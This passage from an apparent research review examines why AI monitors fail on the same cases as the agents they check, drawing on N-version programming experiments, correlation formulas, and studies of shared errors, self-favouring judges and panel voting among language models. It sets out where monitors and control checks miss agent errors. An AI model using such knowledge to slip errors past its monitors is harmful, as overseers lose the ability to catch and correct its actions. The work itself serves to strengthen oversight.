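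Developers therefore can't safely take the recovery rate *r* and disruption rate *d* from someone else's trial, and strong agents leave the least room for error. If an agent fails 5% of its tasks, a monitor helps only if its recovery rate is more than 19 times its disruption rate. For LivePlan with MiniMax-M2.5 on SWE-bench Verified, one of the best results in these trials, the ratio was between 11 and 12. At those rates, LivePlan would make such an agent slightly worse.

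## Why two checkers can fail together: the theory

Even an accurate monitor is of limited use if it errs on the same cases as the agent. The two error rates and the correlation between the errors determine exactly how often both err together. Software engineers studied the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several teams each write their own version.

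### The chance that both err

Let *p*₁ be the share of cases on which the agent errs, and *p*₂ the share on which the monitor would accept the wrong action if the agent proposed it. In the refund example a case is one customer's request, and the monitor errs on Anna Berg's request if it would accept account 4417. The chance that both err on the same case is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

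The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the chance that both err if their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely. The rest of the formula is the extra overlap, which depends on the error correlation *ρ* (0 for independent errors). The formula follows from the definition of correlation and holds for any two yes-or-no events.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply it to false agreement, the event that two models both accept the same false claim. They also give the upper limit on its probability, the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂. The probability reaches that limit when the less accurate checker makes every error the more accurate one makes.

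The table applies the formula to an agent that errs on 10% of cases.

| Monitor's error rate | Error correlation *ρ* | Both err | Share of the agent's errors that the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 5% | 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 50% |
| 15% | 0 | 1.5% | 15% |
| 15% | 0.1 | 2.6% | 26% |
| 15% | 0.3 | 4.7% | 47% |

A monitor that errs on only 5% of cases misses a quarter of this agent's errors if the correlation between their errors is 0.3. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.25 to 0.28 between pairs of open-weight models, so 0.3 is realistic.

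The table also shows when a less accurate monitor lets fewer errors through because it is less similar to the agent. Suppose the shop can choose between a 5% monitor with a correlation of 0.3 and a 15% monitor built on an unrelated model. The 15% monitor lets fewer errors through only if its own correlation with the agent is below about 0.09. If the 5% monitor's correlation were 0.5, that threshold would rise to 0.21. If its correlation were under 0.15, the 15% monitor could let fewer errors through only if its errors overlapped with the agent's less than chance would produce. Choosing the less similar monitor therefore makes sense when the more accurate one is strongly correlated with the agent or only slightly more accurate. The comparison leaves out false alarms, and a less accurate monitor may well raise more of them.

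A small correlation can also be misleading when errors are rare. If the monitor errs on 0.1% of cases and the agent on 10%, the largest possible correlation is 0.095. A correlation of 0.09 would then mean that 95% of the monitor's errors fall on cases the agent also gets wrong. For this reason, Gorbett and colleagues also report the correlation as a share of its maximum.

### Programs written by separate teams

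In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority's answer. Some early systems ran only two versions and compared their results, much like an agent and a monitor. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and switched the signals to red if the results differed.

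The case for the method rested on the assumption that programs fail independently. If each program fails on one input in 1,000, two would then fail together on one in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on one million more inputs and counted a failure whenever any of its 241 outputs for an input differed from those of a reference program.

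Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed at once. The excess over the expected number was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

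One pair of programs failed together as often as their individual failure counts allowed. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 that version 8 failed on. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. The correlation was still only 0.59, because version 20 also failed on 613 inputs that version 8 handled correctly.

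Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings of mathematics. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. But Knight and Leveson's later *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) reports that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs.

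### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the programs had been developed casually and tested too little. Knight and Leveson answered that the programmers had tested their own work, and that the 200 tests were only for deciding which programs entered the experiment. The programs' average failure rate was 0.07%, lower than any rate the critics had published for their own experiments. A later study by Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

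The use of students is a fair concern, but experience did not protect against shared faults. One participant had programmed professionally for more than ten years, and his program's failures correlated with those of a program written by a student at the other university with no professional experience.

Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected that Knight and Leveson counted any input on which a majority of programs failed as a joint failure, although a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority make similar errors. They replied that a system that can't produce an answer has also failed. Joseph's point is stronger for AI monitoring. If a monitor looks up the customer itself and picks a wrong account other than 4417, the mismatch still raises an alarm. If it only accepts or rejects the agent's choice, wrongly accepting that choice raises no alarm.

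The critics also said their own experiments had given different results, but Knight and Leveson found no sign that those experiments had tested independence. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a development method close to the critics' own, did test independence and also rejected it. The main remaining limitation, which Knight and Leveson stated themselves, is that their result concerns a single small problem.

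Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their failures were independent. Changing the language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

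Redundancy helped in both experiments even though the programs did not fail independently. In the original, majority votes among three programs failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, compared with 0.07% for single programs. In the repeat, voting reduced the average from 387 failures per million inputs to 131. However, some groups of three in the original experiment were less reliable than some single programs.

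### Hard cases are enough to cause overlap

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even when their authors never communicate. Let *θ*(*x*) be the chance that a program fails on input *x*, if someone draws the program at random from all those that teams might write. For monitoring, the draw is from the models that a developer might use. On any one input, two separately drawn programs fail independently, so both fail with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

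E[*θ*²] = E[*θ*]² + Var(*θ*).

If failures were independent, the overlap would be E[*θ*]². The variance Var(*θ*) measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. Because variance is never negative, the overlap in this model is always at least E[*θ*]².

Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy, with *θ* = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with *θ* = 0.5. The average failure rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059,

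so independence would give 0.059², or about 0.35%. The actual chance of joint failure is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0251,

or 2.5%, about seven times as high. Almost all of it comes from the hard inputs. If one checker has failed, there is an 85% chance that the input was hard, and the chance that the other fails too rises from 5.9% to 43%. The error correlation is 0.39, although nothing connects the two checkers except the cases they face.

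Independence holds in this model only if every input is equally difficult. Improving a model on easy cases alone therefore makes errors more correlated. If *θ* on the easy inputs fell from 0.01 to 0, the average failure rate would drop to 5%, but joint failures would stay at 2.5% and the correlation would rise to 0.47. This may partly explain why errors were more correlated among more capable models in earlier work that Gorbett and colleagues cite.

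Hard cases also limit what a panel of monitors can achieve by majority vote. On an input where each monitor has a 50% chance of erring, the majority has a 50% chance too, however many vote. In the example, a panel of any size would fail on at least 5% of cases, compared with 5.9% for one monitor. If *θ* on the hard inputs were 0.6, one monitor would fail on 6.9% of cases and a very large panel on about 10%. Eckhardt and Lee showed that extra versions can make a voting system worse in this way. Letting any single monitor block the action catches more errors on hard cases. With five monitors and *θ* = 0.5, all five would miss the error in 0.3% of cases, but a false alarm from any one of them would also interrupt the agent.

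The model describes averages over possible programs, so it can't give the overlap for a particular agent and monitor. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concludes that developers have to measure it. That is feasible if the agent errs on 10% of cases. Among 1,000 labelled cases, a monitor that errs on 5% would share about 5 errors with the agent if their errors were independent, and about 25 if the correlation were 0.3. Measuring the overlap is much harder when failures are rare. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

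### Using different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that the same inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If methods A and B have their own difficulty functions, the chance of joint failure is

E[*θ*_A *θ*_B] = E[*θ*_A] E[*θ*_B] + Cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B).

The covariance is negative when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and overlap then falls below the independent value. Take the earlier example, but let the hard 10% for method A be a different 10% from the hard inputs for method B. Each method still fails on 5.9% of inputs. Joint failures drop to

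0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011,

or 0.11%. That is less than a third of the independent value and about a twenty-third of the figure when both methods find the same inputs hard. By comparison, halving one checker's failure rate on every input, with the hard inputs still shared, would only halve the joint failures.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that a developer could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. In the Knight and Leveson data, the difficulty functions of the programs from the two universities were positively correlated. A positive covariance can still be smaller than the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, so using different methods can reduce joint failures without making the programs fail independently. But if one method is much weaker than the best one, two programs built with the best method may fail together less often than one built with each,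 even if the weaker program mostly fails on different inputs.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a complex component backed by one so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails at its task. The chance that both fail is at most the complex component's failure rate times the probability that the simple one is imperfect, as summarized in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues). Suppose the shop is 95% sure that its rule about verified addresses is perfect. Even if a flawed rule would miss every error the agent makes, the chance that an error gets past is at most the agent's 10% error rate times 5%, or 0.5%. The shop can use this bound without knowing the error correlation. But it is hard to argue that a rule may be perfect if it gets its facts from a language model,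 as in MENTOR.

### Five causes of shared failure in AI monitoring

The formulas describe how much two checkers overlap but not why, and the right remedy depends on the cause. At least five causes can operate between an agent and its monitor.

Some cases are hard for almost any model. If such cases cause the shared failures, unrelated models should fail on the same few, and changing the provider should help little. The most common mistake that Ron and colleagues found fits this pattern. The task called for the smallest circle containing three points, but programs from several agents, in all three languages, computed the circle passing through all three, which can be larger. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about twice as many as predicted by a statistical model fitted to the overlap in errors between pairs.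 Errors in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail, so fewer than 17 problems may have been too hard. Developers can make such cases easier, for example by clarifying the instructions or supplying a calculation tool. They can also send the cases to a person or use a method for which they are not difficult.

Models may also share training data, or one may descend from the other. The overlap in their failures should then depend on how closely they are related, and it should include cases that unrelated models get right. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by the same model tended to fail on the same inputs, and that changing the model reduced this overlap more than changing the programming language did. The natural remedy is a monitor with a different ancestry, but the company behind a model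 is a poor guide to its ancestry. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) instead estimated how differently two models produce text by compressing their answers to unrelated prompts. Pairs that differed more gave the same wrong answer somewhat less often. Groups of five models chosen for these differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

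The agent and monitor may both rely on the same misleading input. Suppose the shop's search tool had an outdated index and returned only the wrong Anna Berg. Replacing the monitor's model would not help, because even a perfect reasoner would have no second account to compare. The monitor needs a separate source of facts, such as the identity service's record of the address that received the code. Aircraft designers use the same idea when they install speed instruments based on different physical principles. Littlewood and colleagues caution that separate inputs don't guarantee independent errors in the software that processes them. Slightly varying the same input is less dependable than using a separate source. When researchers retried programs from the Knight and Leveson experiment on slightly altered inputs, the chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

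The way an agent describes its work can mislead a monitor even when the tool results are correct, as "found the customer's account" might in the refund run. If this happens, the monitor should catch more errors when it reads the same facts without the agent's prose. The remedy is to withhold that prose, as Anthropic does, or to have the monitor choose an account before it sees the agent's choice. But hiding the agent's reasoning can remove useful evidence, as it did in Xu and Gao's tests.

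Finally, a model may favour its own output. Earlier work cited by Gorbett and colleagues found that models used as judges prefer text they generated themselves. If this preference causes shared failures, the monitor should judge an action more strictly when it appears to come from someone else, even with the same facts and wording. Presenting the action as another agent's work, or using a different model as the monitor, should then help.

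The table lists the expected effect of four changes on each cause.

| Cause of shared failure | Monitor built on an unrelated model | Separate source of facts | Agent's prose removed | Action presented as another agent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | Little | Helps if facts were missing | None | None |
| Common training or ancestry | Helps | Helps if it exposes the error | Little | None |
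| Same misleading input | None | Helps | None | None |
| Agent's framing | Uncertain | Helps if it contradicts the agent | Helps | Little |
| Favour towards own output | Helps | Little | May help | Helps |

Using a monitor model unrelated to the agent's should reduce failures from both shared ancestry and self-favour, so a trial that only replaces the monitor's model can't separate the two causes. To isolate self-favour, researchers have to keep the model and the action fixed and change only the action's stated author.

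## Experiments on errors that models share

Researchers usually measure how far two models' errors overlap by giving both the same questions and comparing the answers. This requires no agent or workflow, so they have done it with hundreds of models and thousands of questions, far more than any live trial of monitors has used. The experiments consistently show that models share many errors, but they are much weaker evidence for the common advice to choose a monitor from a different model family than the agent's.

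### Correcting for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions just because both are right. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore introduced a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

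CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies as the real pair would agree if their errors were independent and each model's errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 if the real models agree no more often than that, and it approaches 1 if they always agree.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with five options each, and each model gets 80 right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4, and they would pick the same wrong option on 1 of those 4. Chance agreement is therefore 65%. Suppose the models are actually both right on 70 questions and both wrong on 10.

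| Same wrong option chosen | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| On 8 of the 10 shared errors | 78% | 0.37 |
| On 2 of the 10 shared errors | 72% | 0.20 |

An older measure, error consistency, is based only on whether each model was right, so it is 0.375 in both cases. The difference between the two cases matters for a monitor that works out its own answer, because the agent's error would be hidden only if the monitor reached the same wrong answer.

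CAPA also accounts for the models' confidence. In an example from the paper, two models answer two questions and favour the first option each time, but it is right only once. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Their top answers always match, so error consistency is 1. But if each model drew its answers at random from its own probabilities, the two would agree 61% of the time, against 50.5% by chance, so CAPA is 0.21.

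### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. They took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
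| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The expected figures are probably too low, because writers of multiple-choice tests try to make the wrong options tempting, and some are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the observed figures. Tieman and Markou dealt with the first problem by estimating the chance rate for each pair from other models' wrong answers.

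Some pairs of models were almost identical. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the models were related. A team that chose one to monitor the other because they came from different developers would gain almost nothing.

A regression separated the effects of developer, architecture and accuracy. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised the rate of identical wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, the developer effect was only 2.2 points, but accuracy had a larger effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer 13.5 points more often than two average models on HELM, compared with 5 points more often on Hugging Face.

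Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and compared their ratings with those of humans. Here too, more accurate models had more correlated errors, but the effect of sharing a developer was small enough to be due to chance.

### What shared errors do to a judge

A model that judges another model's work can approve errors that both models make. Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same developer or family as the judge. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge that has the wrong answer marks the right one as an error. A weak monitor of a strong agent could therefore miss the errors it shares with the agent and raise false alarms.

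Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 hard questions from MMLU-Pro, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. They used the chosen options to compute CAPA similarity scores. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. After controlling for the accuracy of the models being marked, the researchers found correlations between 0.35 and 0.65, with the four lowest values belonging to the four largest judges.

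In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and from Llama-3.1-70B. It marked 71% of the Qwen2.5-7B answers as correct but only 67% of the Llama answers, although the Llama model had been more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

A judge that knows the same facts as a model will recognise more of its correct answers, so a high mark does not always mean the judge missed an error. But when Goel and colleagues compared the judges with a panel of judges that had the answer key, they found that the judges passed too many wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B caught the errors of weak models well but became more lenient as the models it marked got stronger.

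### Stronger models and newer models

Both papers found that more accurate models share more errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. CAPA rose with accuracy on both test sets. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty explains little of the trend.

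Later experiments confirm that newer models share errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* measured error correlations among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation was 0.46 on a mix of mostly easy benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. The trend with capability has less support, because these averages describe one set of models at one time. A proper test would repeat the comparison across accuracy bands with the models of late 2026.

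Models also share errors on questions that don't give them options to choose from. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

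### Two models that accept the same false claim

A monitor often has to accept or reject a proposed action rather than choose among options. Gorbett and colleagues studied a simple version of that task by giving 15 open-weight models, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, claims to accept or reject. The claims came from five datasets, which covered short facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, inferences from a text, and the tone of film reviews. The study included 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

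Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, and in a live workflow nobody knows this in advance. Gorbett and colleagues therefore paired claims with their opposites, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, and false agreement cannot be lower than that.

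In the refund run, the two claims could be "account 4417 belongs to the customer", which is false, and "account 4417 belongs to someone else". The agent and the monitor can share the error in several ways.

| Agent accepts | Monitor accepts | Shared error | Counted in the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims | Both claims | Yes | Yes |
| Both claims | Only the false claim | Yes | No |
| Only the false claim | Both claims | Yes | No |
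| Only the false claim | Only the false claim | Yes | No |

The last row is the dangerous one because a check for contradictions finds nothing. Both models' verdicts consistently treat account 4417 as the customer's, exactly as they would if it were. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts cannot give a higher lower bound without assumptions about which claims are true.

In the worked example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. False agreement is therefore 10%, and the floor is 6%.

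The floor caught 71% to 98% of false agreement between the models' own yes-or-no answers, depending on the dataset. But the models tended to say yes to everything, which produces many contradictions. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds to remove this tendency, the floor caught 30% to 78%. For one type of activation probe on the passage questions, it caught only 5%. In 73% of those shared errors, both probes had consistently chosen the false claim.

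A low floor is therefore poor evidence that an agent and its monitor make different errors. Training a model to give consistent answers to opposite claims lowers the floor, even if the model gets no better at telling which claim is true. On three of the datasets, with adjusted thresholds, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the floor alone could establish only that at least 2% to 11% were.

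### Reading activations instead of answers

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether two models share fewer errors when a probe reads their activations. They used mass-mean probes, which measure whether a claim's activations lie closer to the average for true claims or for false ones, and logistic probes, which learn a dividing line between the two. The table compares the mass-mean probes with the models' own answers, adjusted to accept claims equally often. It splits false agreement into the overlap that independent errors would cause and the extra overlap due to correlation.

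| | Models' answers | Mass-mean probes |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Overlap expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Extra overlap from correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Error correlation | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer, and their errors were no more independent than the errors in the models' answers. Logistic probes gave the same result, reducing false agreement from 14.5% to 8.8% while the extra overlap stayed at about 4%. The probes also had an advantage because the researchers trained them on labelled claims, while the models answered without training for the task.

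Naagarajan and Streif found that an activation detector and a text detector caught different failures in the same agent. This does not conflict with the result from Gorbett and colleagues, who read two models in the same way and compared the models' errors.

Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. The experiments therefore tested two ways to detect errors among the claims that both probes accepted. A classifier trained on labelled false agreements reached an AUROC of 0.82 with mass-mean probes, but only 0.64 on datasets it had not seen. A simpler method ranks the accepted claims by how close the less confident probe came to rejecting them. It needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes, and reached an AUROC of 0.71 with mass-mean probes and 0.77 with logistic ones. A monitor could use such a ranking to send its least confident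 approvals to a person.

### Nine judges, about two votes

If one monitor shares the agent's errors, a developer may try a panel. Averaging *k* independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by *k*. If every two votes have correlation *φ*, the variance of the average is instead

(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) / *k*

times that of a single vote. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance, which is

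*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula, which comes from survey statistics, to nine models from seven families. They included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

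9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 votes.

The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated. A second method, which uses the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix and drops that assumption, gave 2.16.

As the panel grows, *n* approaches 1/*φ*, so lowering the correlation helps far more than adding judges.

| Judges | Effective votes at *φ* = 0.391 | Effective votes at *φ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
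| 3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Unlimited | 2.6 | 5.0 |

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. On two similar datasets, the panel was 6.5 and 2.5 points worse than its best member. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimous approval from several models therefore does not make a verdict nearly certain.

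Ambiguity in the test items explains only part of the result. Many items were ambiguous, and a model's answer could be reasonable even when most annotators disagreed with it. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. On RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses and the panel was right 92.7% of the time, they were equivalent to 1.99. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference, and asking for written reasoning lowered the figure to 1.94.

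Kohli estimates that an independent panel would have been right about 94% of the time, and attributes only 6.8% of the shortfall to shared difficulty. However, Kohli measures difficulty by how much people disagree about an item, and an item can be easy for people but hard for every model. The hard cases in Eckhardt and Lee's theory could therefore still be the main cause of the shortfall.

### Cases that every model gets wrong

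If all the models in a pool fail on a share *β* of cases, voting or any other method that selects one of their answers can be right on at most 1 − *β* of cases. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so *β* was 5.2% and the maximum accuracy was 94.8%. With only 17 such problems, the true *β* could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

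The best single model scored 83.6%, so perfect selection would have added 11 points. But on an easier set of questions, where the paper tested four methods for predicting which of 15 models to trust, the best method captured only 9% of the possible gain.

Pairwise correlations aren't enough to calculate the largest share of an agent's errors that several monitors can catch together. Suppose an agent and two monitors each err on 100 of 1,000 cases, and any two of them share 20 errors. If the 20 shared errors are the same for every pair, both monitors miss 20 of the agent's errors. If there is no case on which all three err, the two monitors together catch all of the agent's errors. The error rates and correlations are the same in both situations, so a developer who plans to use several monitors has to count the cases that all of them miss.

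Multiple-choice tests hide many of the questions that every model would otherwise get wrong, because when dozens of models answer, at least one is likely to choose the right option by luck. The paper put 79 graduate-level science questions to the same models with and without answer options. There were 10 questions that every model got wrong without options, but none that every model got wrong with them.

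The ceiling applies less strictly to monitors than to voters, because a monitor can stop a run without knowing what the agent should have done. But if every monitor accepts account 4417, no rule for combining their verdicts will stop the payment.

### Does a different model family help?

The three studies that compared related and unrelated models found that errors were less correlated between model families than within them, though the size of the difference varied. The first two rows come from Gorbett and colleagues, the next two from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, and the last from Kohli.

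| Test | Error correlation within a family | Error correlation between families |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false claims, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| True-or-false claims, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |

These differences did little to reduce false agreement in the one study that measured it. With mass-mean probes, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% between them. With logistic probes, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% between them, so mixing families seemed to increase it slightly.

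This is partly because two of the five families had only one model each. Those two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% in both groups, but the one-point advantage with mass-mean probes remained. When they compared only models of similar size, they could not rule out chance as the explanation for that advantage. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer can predict very little about a particular pair from the models' families.

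The result may depend on how often these models erred. Their probes were wrong on roughly a fifth of the claims, and two such probes would share many errors even if the errors were independent. If both error rates are 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%, or by about a sixth. If both are 2%, the same change reduces joint errors from 0.75% to 0.55%, or by about a quarter. Mixing families could therefore help more with accurate models, if the difference in correlation persists at low error rates.

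Kohli's results are less encouraging. The three most correlated pairs of judges each combined models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, less than the full panel. Kohli attributes this to the best judges concentrating their errors on the same hard items, which fits the earlier finding that more accurate models share more errors.

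Using a different model as the monitor seems to reduce shared errors much more than choosing one from a different family. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* compared repeated samples from the best single model with answers from six models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 between samples from the same model and 0.42 between different models. If an agent and its monitor each err on 10% of cases, the monitor misses 82% of the agent's errors at a correlation of 0.80 and 48% at 0.42. At the MMLU-Pro correlations in the table, switching from a related model to an unrelated one would only lower the share of missed errors from 46% to 44%.

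The benefit of variety also depends on the models being similarly accurate. On MMLU-Pro, majority votes by three-model panels were on average 10 points less accurate than the panel's best member, because weaker models outvoted it. When the models had similar accuracy, a panel of three different models beat three samples from the best model by 2.7 points.

Developers may do better to measure how models differ than to rely on the models' names. Tieman and Markou's compression measure was linked to shared wrong answers on all ten of their benchmarks, although the average correlation was modest (−0.22). When they held that measure fixed, differences in the meaning of the models' answers did not predict fewer shared wrong answers.

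### From fixed questions to agent workflows

In these experiments, each model usually received a fixed question or claim. A monitor instead reads what an agent has already done, which could increase or reduce the overlap in their errors.

The correlation between an agent's errors and its monitor's could be higher than in these experiments, because the agent's action gives the monitor a wrong answer to agree with and both may rely on the same misleading tool result. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may correlate more when one model checks another's output. The correlation could also be lower, because many agent errors are slips, such as losing track of a number after 20 steps, and a monitor reading the record afresh has no reason to repeat them. The monitor may also see a failed test or a second search result, and recognising a bad action can be easier than choosing a good one.

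Evidence from code review suggests that checking is not always easy even for recent models. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code that coding agents had written without supervision. Half were wrong, and the researchers matched each wrong piece with a correct one that the same agent had written for the same request.

Seven reviewers, including four Claude models and Kimi K3, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Reviewers accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in only 4% to 19% of the matched pairs. No reviewer's rejection rate for wrong code exceeded its rejection rate for correct code by more than 15 percentage points. Choosing a reviewer from another developer therefore mostly changed how readily it approved code, and barely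 improved its ability to tell wrong code from correct code. The reviewers might have done better with more information.

Other studies vary how the checking model is related to the model it checks, but they test only finished work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) has models check their own solutions, those of related models and those of unrelated models. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) has one model write a program and another review it, then counts the errors that the review fixed and those it introduced. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares a reviewer in the same conversation with one that starts afresh and one built on a different model. It found that the findings of reviewers built on the same model overlapped by 52.2%, so a second review by the same model can turn up something new.

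No published trial appears to have varied the monitor's model family on live agent workflows while keeping its accuracy the same. The Cadence trial tried three monitor models, all from developers other than the agent's, but they probably differed in strength, so the trial can't isolate the effect of family. The Sentry trial used the same model as agent and monitor and did not test an unrelated monitor.

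Such a trial would be fairly simple. It needs two agents, A and B, from unrelated families, and a monitor built on each agent's model. Both monitors judge both agents' errors. Suppose monitor A misses 40% of agent A's errors and 30% of agent B's, while monitor B misses 35% of each. A generally weaker monitor couldn't explain monitor A's 10-point gap, because it would miss more of both agents' errors. Nor could harder errors from agent A, because monitor B judged the same errors and showed no gap. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take up to about 700 errors from each agent.

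## Experiments on models that judge their own actions

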